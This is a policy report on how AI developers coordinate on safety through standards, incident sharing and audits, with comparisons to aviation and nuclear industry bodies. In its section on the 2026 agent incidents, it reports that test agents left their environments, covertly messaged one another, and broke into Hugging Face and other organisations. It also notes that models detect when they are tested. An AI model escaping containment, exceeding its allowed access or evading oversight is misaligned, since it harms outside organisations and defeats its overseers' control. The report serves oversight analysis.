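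The certification may be weaker than it sounds. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk Scott Perry gave shortly before the launch, describes a plan to start with two levels of assurance and let companies declare their own compliance. Auditing was complicated, and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Staff do vet applications, but reading a company's diagrams is a much lighter check than trying to break its product.

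Adoption is hard to judge. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, a post on a software company's blog, reports that the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, had more than 6,000 members by late 2025. Joining costs a company little and doesn't certify its products. The post also describes a wide gap in early 2026 between products that claimed to support C2PA and products on the official list, but gives no figure for it. A better measure would be the share of newly published pictures that still carry a valid credential when people see them online, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

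The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, warns that wide adoption may also lead people to distrust a picture simply because it has no credential. A witness who removes the credential to stay anonymous might then find it harder to convince anyone. C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information.

Outsiders can check compliance with both standards without relying much on a company's honesty about its finished product. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try the public prompts on it, and anyone with a signed picture can check the signature. But a capability assessment takes place inside the company before release, so a rule about it needs precise wording and someone with the access to check compliance. SAFA's founders will face problems with both wording and access if they write testing standards.

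### How the voting rule affects strictness

A rule about testing before release is also harder to agree on than a file format, because it delays some companies more than others. Suppose five firms want a common minimum testing period. They would accept at most 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and each votes for any proposal up to its limit.

| Proposed minimum | Firms that would vote for it |
|---|---|
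| 5 days | 5 |
| 10 days | 4 |
| 20 days | 3 |
| 30 days | 2 |
| 40 days | 1 |

The strictest rule the five firms can pass is 5 days if they need unanimity, 10 days if they need four votes, and 20 days if they need a simple majority. Changing only the voting requirement from unanimity to a majority makes the strictest possible rule four times as strict. You can find the strictest possible rule for any such group by listing the members' limits from highest to lowest and counting down to the number of votes required.

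These are upper limits. If the firm with the 5-day limit writes the proposal, it can offer 5 days, and the others may accept because they prefer that to no rule.

Admitting a new member can matter as much as changing the voting rule. If a sixth firm joins with a limit of 2 days, a unanimous vote can require at most 2 days. A simple majority now takes four votes, and the fourth-highest limit is 10 days, so the strictest rule a majority can pass is half what it was before the firm joined.

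But the majority rule binds two firms to a longer period than they would accept, and in a voluntary association they can leave. The 20-day rule would then cover only three firms, and the two outside it would be those in the greatest hurry. If the remaining three had accepted 20 days only because they expected their rivals to wait too, their limits would fall and the rule could collapse. A 5-day rule that everyone keeps may be worth more. A majority vote works better where members can't easily leave, as with a broker who needs FINRA membership to do business with the public.

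The example also treats each firm's limit as fixed, but customers and governments can change it. Suppose a large customer persuades the most reluctant firm to accept 15 days instead of 5. Under unanimity, the rule can then rise to 10 days, the next firm's limit. Under a simple majority, nothing changes, because the firm with the 20-day limit still has the deciding vote. A government that threatens to legislate can raise every firm's limit at once, which is probably why industries so often write rules when a law looks likely.

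The number of days of testing is also a crude measure of strictness, because five days of hard testing by a skilled team can reveal more than 40 days of easy questions. Firms that can't agree on a number may settle for "adequate testing", which they can all sign. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree about the timing of their releases.

### The British plan for best practice

The UK government is trying to influence these texts without passing a law. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for the secure and suitably transparent development of the most capable AI. On 12 October the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, explained its part in this in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies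 use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It plans to work with developers and others on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements.

During a routine cyber test run by the AI Security Institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident and then changed the security of its testing systems. If a specialist government laboratory can lose control of a test, the methods for containing agents are probably not ready to become a fixed standard, but the need for one is fairly obvious.

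An association's text could become binding in several steps. The FMF describes what its members do, and the institute works with them and outside experts to turn the best of these practices into recommendations. A formal standards organisation then rewrites the recommendations as requirements, and finally a law or a large customer makes compliance compulsory. The process can stop at any step.

Government institutes have some advantages as go-betweens. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists their technical expertise, international focus and ability to bring people together. They also have no model of their own to release, so they lose nothing if testing takes longer. Their international network, whose ten members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security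 Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The British institute's weakness is its dependence on the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make them share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that dislikes a draft can become less helpful about access, which the institute needs to know what good practice looks like. The institute may therefore end up with a text that its most reluctant important partner can accept, which is close to what the unanimity rule produces.

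US agencies have taken a similar approach. NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that members of a NIST consortium commented on the text. Some of the practices, such as notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, are specific enough to become requirements.

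Formal standards can take a long time to become compulsory. The American toy safety standard took more than 30 years to go from an industry text to a federal requirement. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a standard for testing those models would need to enter law or customers' contracts sooner, and would then need regular revision.

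## Sharing information about threats and incidents

A standard can take years to write, but developers sometimes need to hear about a problem within days. If someone finds a way to get one company's model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same trick may work on its competitors' models. Publishing a warning would teach the trick to people who want to use it, but a confidential exchange lets the company tell only its competitors.

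### Sharing, reporting and response

"Information sharing" can mean almost anything a company tells an outsider about safety. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, uses the term more narrowly and distinguishes it from incident reporting and incident response.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
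|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before anything has gone wrong | After an event that meets a set definition, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | A company tells a public authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if necessary |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
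| Usual basis | Voluntary | A law or an order | The company's own plans |

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while its developer is testing it. Stopping the agent and helping the hospital recover is incident response. Notifying the regulator is incident reporting. Telling other developers how the agent got out, so that they can check their own tests, is information sharing. A company could do the first two perfectly without helping its competitors avoid the same mistake.

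The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does only the information sharing, and it said in slides for a NIST workshop two days after the brief came out that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

The brief recommends designing the exchange so that using it doesn't accidentally trigger a duty to report. If telling a competitor about a near miss obliged a company to file a report with a regulator, the company would probably tell its competitors less. But the recommendation also suits the FMF's members, who could discuss a serious failure among themselves without any government hearing about it.

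The brief would also leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want the law to cover more of them. They argue that US state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so companies could easily report surprising behaviour or a security failure even when nobody was hurt. The two sides are closer on timing. The FMF worries that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company busy with repairs could send a simple notice first and a full report later.

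### How the FMF's exchange works

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the FMF had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. Information qualifies if it concerns a vulnerability, a threat or a "capability of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). A notice about a threat might describe an attacker or a method of attack. Capabilities of concern include helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

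The FMF chose narrow categories because its notices are meant for the teams that build defences, who would soon stop reading if most were about minor faults. Any member may send information but is not required to. So far, only other members receive it.

Recipients may use what they learn for nine safety or security purposes, including detecting attackers, testing models, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents, and training a model to close a known safety gap. A company that hears about a competitor's jailbreak can try it on its own model, but none of the nine purposes would allow its sales staff to mention the jailbreak to a customer.

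Information about capabilities of concern is the hardest to share without revealing trade secrets. If OpenAI tells Google that an unreleased model can carry out a long cyberattack by itself, Google also learns roughly how far OpenAI has got. Even if a rule limits how Google may use that information, its managers will still know it when they plan their next model. Jailbreaks are easier to share, because a company can pass on the prompt and describe what happened without revealing how it built the model, who its customers are or when it plans to release the next one.

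The Frontier Model Forum says it has built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It hasn't published its information-sharing agreement, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that misuses a notice, or whether a member can send one anonymously. Anonymity would offer little protection in a group of six, since the other members could often guess who sent the notice.

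A company that reports its own flaw uses staff time and may embarrass itself, while its competitors benefit. It will do this willingly only if it expects them to do the same. With so few members, everyone can see who never contributes, which encourages reporting. But if one company exploits a notice commercially, the others could quickly become more cautious about sharing.

### What the members have shared

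In November 2025, eight months after the signing, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said the details of how the agreement was being implemented and used were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gave some of these details in a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The update says that members had shared information of all three kinds, and it mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The FMF had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could equally come from a scientist or an attacker. In May, the FMF added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

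The update includes no dates or cases and does not give the number of notices, so readers cannot tell whether the exchange handled five in a year or 500. The FMF has given only two specific examples, both from before the agreement. It arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on threats. Those companies published the material anyway, so the examples are weak evidence of how members treat information they would rather keep private.

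Some of the best evidence that members use the channel comes from the press. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Chinese competitors were allegedly doing it with American models, in breach of the American companies' terms of service. Sharing information helps because a copier blocked by one company can move on to another.

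Meserole told Congress that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can then use it freely if the copy's developer releases it openly. But copying also costs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google money, and the company that reports it is the victim. The Bloomberg report is therefore decent evidence that competitors will use the channel when it is in their commercial interest, but weaker evidence that a company will use it to admit that its own safeguards failed. Meserole also asked for clearer legal guidance on distillation in particular, which suggests that members aren't sure how much they may tell one another.

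### An exchange that publishes its numbers

The FMF's brief recommends learning from aviation and from nuclear power, where operators also review one another's plants. US aviation has an information exchange that outsiders can judge. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

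The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports. NASA's analysts read them, sometimes phone the person for details, and then remove names and other identifying details. If a report describes a continuing hazard, they alert someone who can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database.

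The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify.

NASA has received more than two million reports, typically around 100,000 a year in recent years. Its monthly newsletter lists how many reports each group sent and how many alerts NASA issued. Anyone can therefore read what people reported and see whether the system is still used. The totals don't show how often dangerous events happen, since most people choose whether to report.

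The FMF can't fairly be expected to report similar numbers, because it has only six members, while hundreds of thousands of people can report to NASA. A few dozen serious notices a year might be a good result. Meserole has argued that channels for frontier AI should focus on signal rather than volume, and publishing a total could tempt members to send trivial notices. The FMF could reduce this temptation by also publishing how many notices led another company to change a safeguard, and neither figure would help an attacker.

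### The 2026 agent incidents

In summer and autumn 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and, in some cases, got into other organisations' computers. Other developers were running similar tests, so an early warning would have been useful. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The later dates come from Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) and *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly summary by the law firm Fladgate.

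| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices test agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage; it later restarts the tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent |
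| 20–21 July | OpenAI works out that the agents were its own and announces it |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its own tests and finds three incidents, the oldest from April |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| Early August | News reports describe similar behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute |
| By the end of September | Google and Meta have also confirmed that they failed to contain agents |

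Nothing public shows that the FMF circulated a warning about any of this, and the companies' own accounts don't mention any other association. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described contacting Hugging Face, the owners of other services that the agents had used, and the maker of some flawed software. It didn't mention contacting an association or any other AI developer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* attributes what the public knows about the recent incidents to independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators.

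Members may have warned one another privately, as the agreement allows, but Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public announcement and gives that announcement as the reason.

A warning in May might have made a real difference, because Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it started looking. OpenAI could have advised the other members to check whether their test agents could reach the internet, and this would have revealed little about its own systems. But OpenAI could hardly have given that warning, because the security managers who handled the July outage didn't yet know about the messages or understand what they meant.

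The agreement's wording may also have been a problem. An agent that attacks outside systems seems to fit "capabilities of concern", which include autonomy and offensive cyber abilities. A badly configured test environment fits less clearly into any of the three categories, because the fault lies in the computers around the model. Such faults can affect several companies. Sibenco, an Australian legal and advisory firm, points out that the Anthropic incidents, one at Meta and a second at OpenAI all arose in test environments run by the same outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly three days later. Irregular may have told its other customers immediately, but an association whose members share a supplier could have made sure they were told.

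Hugging Face isn't a member of the FMF, so it had no access to the exchange. If it could have asked all the large developers whether the attacking agent was theirs, OpenAI might have identified its agents some days sooner. The agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) proposes a new exchange in which the main model and cloud providers would work together to detect and disrupt AI agents that attack computer systems. The FMF could host much of this, since the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are already members. It would still have to admit companies like Hugging Face, but its expansion plans start with other frontier developers.

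The companies did share a lot in public. OpenAI's researchers described the Hugging Face attack at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Anthropic urged other laboratories to review their tests, as it had reviewed its own. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Public warnings reach testing firms, possible victims and developers outside the FMF. A private channel is most useful earlier, when a company has seen something worrying but doesn't know enough to publish.

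That period can be long. Manifold Security, an AI security company, counted 59 publicly reported incidents of harmful, unintended actions by agents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, including the time before anyone noticed. The oldest of Anthropic's first three incidents went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic published six days after finding it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August because the AI-assisted search had missed it.

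Disclosures also often leave out the details other developers would most want. Manifold found that only 24% fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. Companies might be more willing to share such details with a few competitors under a confidentiality agreement than to publish them.

Reporting every incident to the FMF wouldn't work either. According to Fladgate, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. NASA can handle 100,000 reports a year because it pays specialists to read them. The FMF has a small budget and many other tasks, so its members would have to agree on which incidents are serious or unusual enough to share.

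Mandatory reporting didn't fill the gap in the United States. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. As Arnold and Llerena explain, three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent can break into another company's computers without the incident fitting any of the four kinds. GovAI notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

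OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended) and that the company was writing its own framework. Writing a shared standard would be natural work for an association. In a May brief, the FMF called for precise definitions of a reportable incident but didn't propose any. SAFA's founders want its work to include rules for reporting incidents.

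## Testing and auditing member companies

An information exchange can only circulate what its members have noticed and chosen to share. To learn anything else about a member, such as whether it runs the tests it describes, an association has to send someone to check. The visit is an audit if that person compares what they find with a written standard.

### What an audit needs

An audit needs five things, and it can fail for lack of any one of them:

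- A standard that a company can fail. Without one, the auditor can only offer an opinion.
- Access to the evidence, which may mean documents, computer systems, models or staff.
- An auditor who understands the evidence and has time to go through it.
- A finding that reaches people outside the team under examination.
- Somebody who has to act on the finding, such as a board that must fix the problem or a regulator that can stop a release.

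An audit's result can depend entirely on what the auditor has access to. The earlier virology rule requires members to test the final version of a model at least 20 days before release. If a company tests a model on 1 March, retrains it on 10 March to improve its chemistry, and releases it on 25 March without retesting it, the company has broken the rule, but an auditor with limited access may not find out.

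| What the auditor may see | What the auditor would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| The company's testing policy | The policy matches the rule |
| The policy and the test report | The company tested 24 days before release, so it complied |
| The policy, the report and a log of model versions | The company never tested the version it released |
| All of these, and the staff | An engineer asked for a second test and a manager refused |

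An honest auditor would clear this company after seeing only the test report but fail it after seeing the version log. The company may also control what the auditor publishes. If it can veto the audit report, the public learns nothing. Even if it can only remove confidential details, the public may read about "a departure from the testing schedule" without knowing that it concerned viruses.

An auditor who depends on a company's fee has a reason to report favourably on it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors they chose often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system on about half of 473 factories. They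 assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the central fund mattered by itself. Repeating a measurement of a chimney's smoke is also much easier than rechecking a judgement that an AI model isn't deceptive.

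Many AI evaluators are non-profits, and some refuse payment from the companies they assess. But they still depend on those companies for access, and an evaluator that annoys a company may not get to test its next model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the evaluation group METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

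This dependence shows in how little time evaluators get. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four, and had to reduce what it tested. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Some proposed bills would require independent verification, but no law did when NPR reported in September 2026, so an evaluator who found the terms unacceptable could only refuse the work.

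More time would not fix the problems with the tests themselves. Researchers told NPR that test results often provide little information about how a model will behave outside the test, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. An auditor can therefore be more confident about whether a company followed its testing procedure than about whether the model is safe. Checking that the company followed its procedure is still useful, even though the procedure itself may be weak.

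### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The US nuclear industry has run an audit system with all five parts for decades. It created the system after a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the signs. Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, had dealt with the same fault 18 months earlier, but no effective warning had reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission urged the utilities to set and police their own standards. The utilities were already planning to do so, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined.

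The utilities had a strong interest in one another's safety. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study of INPO's early years, reports that they believed another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and people who run or maintain reactors for other utilities. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews, read records and question staff, then compare what they find with INPO's written objectives. They present their findings to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, and the utility must explain how it will correct each problem.

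The plant also gets a rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings because it thinks staff will be more candid with inspectors if what they say stays out of the newspapers. But it shows them to people whose opinion matters to the utility. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed every plant's rating to the chief executives. An executive with a poorly rated plant sat among peers who knew that an accident there could ruin their own companies.

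A bad rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plant owners to carry property insurance, so a utility would have great difficulty leaving INPO and continuing to run a reactor.

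The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up this system with its power to fine a plant's owner or shut the plant. The NRC does its own inspections, and its staff can read INPO's evaluation reports. It has also relied on INPO to accredit training programmes. The public has much less access. A group connected with the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued the NRC for its copies of INPO reports on plant events, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

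INPO's best-known intervention was at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. Its evaluators had criticised the plant for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not done enough in response. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The company drew up a recovery plan, which INPO judged inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing letter that blamed its senior management and called for a change in corporate culture. Philadelphia Electric's president and chairman both left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989.

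INPO showed real power by helping to force out Philadelphia Electric's leaders, but its peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted. INPO had known about Peach Bottom's weaknesses long before the shutdown, and years of poor evaluations had not changed the company. The letter had such an effect partly because the NRC had already closed the plant and Philadelphia Electric was paying for replacement electricity.

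A different weakness emerged later at Davis-Besse, the plant with the early valve fault. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure water. Investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years, so INPO's teams would have visited while it was happening.

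The NRC also missed it, even though it stations inspectors at nuclear plants. It had let the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks. In 2006 FirstEnergy accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million under a deal that spared it prosecution. A reviewer who visits every two years depends heavily on the records the plant keeps between visits. INPO responded by having its members examine how their managers weighed production against safety, and in 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture.

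Nuclear plants became more reliable under INPO. The average US reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities make more money when their reactors run without interruption.

AI companies would find two features of INPO hard to copy. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from another utility could inspect a plant without learning anything that would win its customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Google's training systems would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. Reactors also change slowly enough for infrequent inspections to keep up, but an auditor who visited an AI company every two years would miss several generations of models.

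### The White House Accord

The AI industry's most prominent joint promise on auditing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories on 29 September as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House's later statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

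Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives from the software company Palantir didn't sign either. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the Accord doesn't cover all of the Forum's members, though it does cover xAI and Nvidia, which have never joined the Forum.

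Zuckerberg was the main architect of the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relayed reports that the idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch while Huang gathered support. The accord fits Zuckerberg's view that each company should answer for its own products. Its opening makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

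Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
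3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to put the measures into law later.

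The Accord outlines a reasonable audit system, with an auditor and a board committee that is supposed to act on the findings. But as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the text does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. It also contains no dates or penalties. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words and noted that the text uses the advisory "should" throughout. The final sentence is firmer, since it commits each company to implementing the controls and audits. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it has no other binding force.

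The dates came two months later, on 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes what the White House announced that evening.

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
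| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan (a "roadmap") for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have agreed to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early could help a company write sensible standards, but would later be checking their own advice. The White House statement, as CNA quoted it, refers to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own. If so, six companies could all pass their audits while meeting quite different standards.

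The commitment on boards is weaker than the others because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting. Stan notes that there is no set date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. All the pledges remain voluntary.

The White House statement doesn't name any auditors. OpenAI has named four outside assessors and presents their work as part of meeting its Accord commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic had already announced arrangements with Accenture and METR. Neither company seems to have said which of these, if any, is its "external auditor" for the December deadline. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX don't appear to have named anyone by 6 December. If SAFA is set up and certifies auditors, as its founders reportedly plan, companies could eventually choose from an approved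 list, but that is very unlikely to happen by the end of the month.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements grew out of a more ambitious promise. In the 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that Altman replied that this was a great idea and OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay, but neither xAI nor Google appears to have put such evaluators in place.

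An ordinary outside evaluator gets a model shortly before release and tests it remotely. An embedded evaluator works in the company's offices, on its computers, and can also investigate how the model came to behave as it does. In the made-up virology case, an outside evaluator would read the test report, while an embedded one could also find the log of model versions.

OpenAI had already given outsiders some of this access after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated, at first with two days on site and eventually with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Although they were experts with real access, they couldn't read all the material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong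 or overconfident, or missed key details.

By early December, five organisations had agreed to do embedded work at the two companies.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | How Anthropic trains, builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays Accenture, which also sells Anthropic's products |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may redact a few kinds of information |
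| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may freely talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on unreleased models |
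| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

#### Anthropic

In mid-September, Anthropic was the first to name an embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators then published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Accenture may do the work honestly, but it would risk an established business relationship whenever it published something damaging to Anthropic.

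The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is closer to what Amodei described. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic had also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

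METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request the removal of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of its models' architecture, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

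METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need that approval to publish.

Two METR reports from 5 November show how much redaction can matter. They come from a separate project that began before the embedded programme and gave Anthropic wider rights to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

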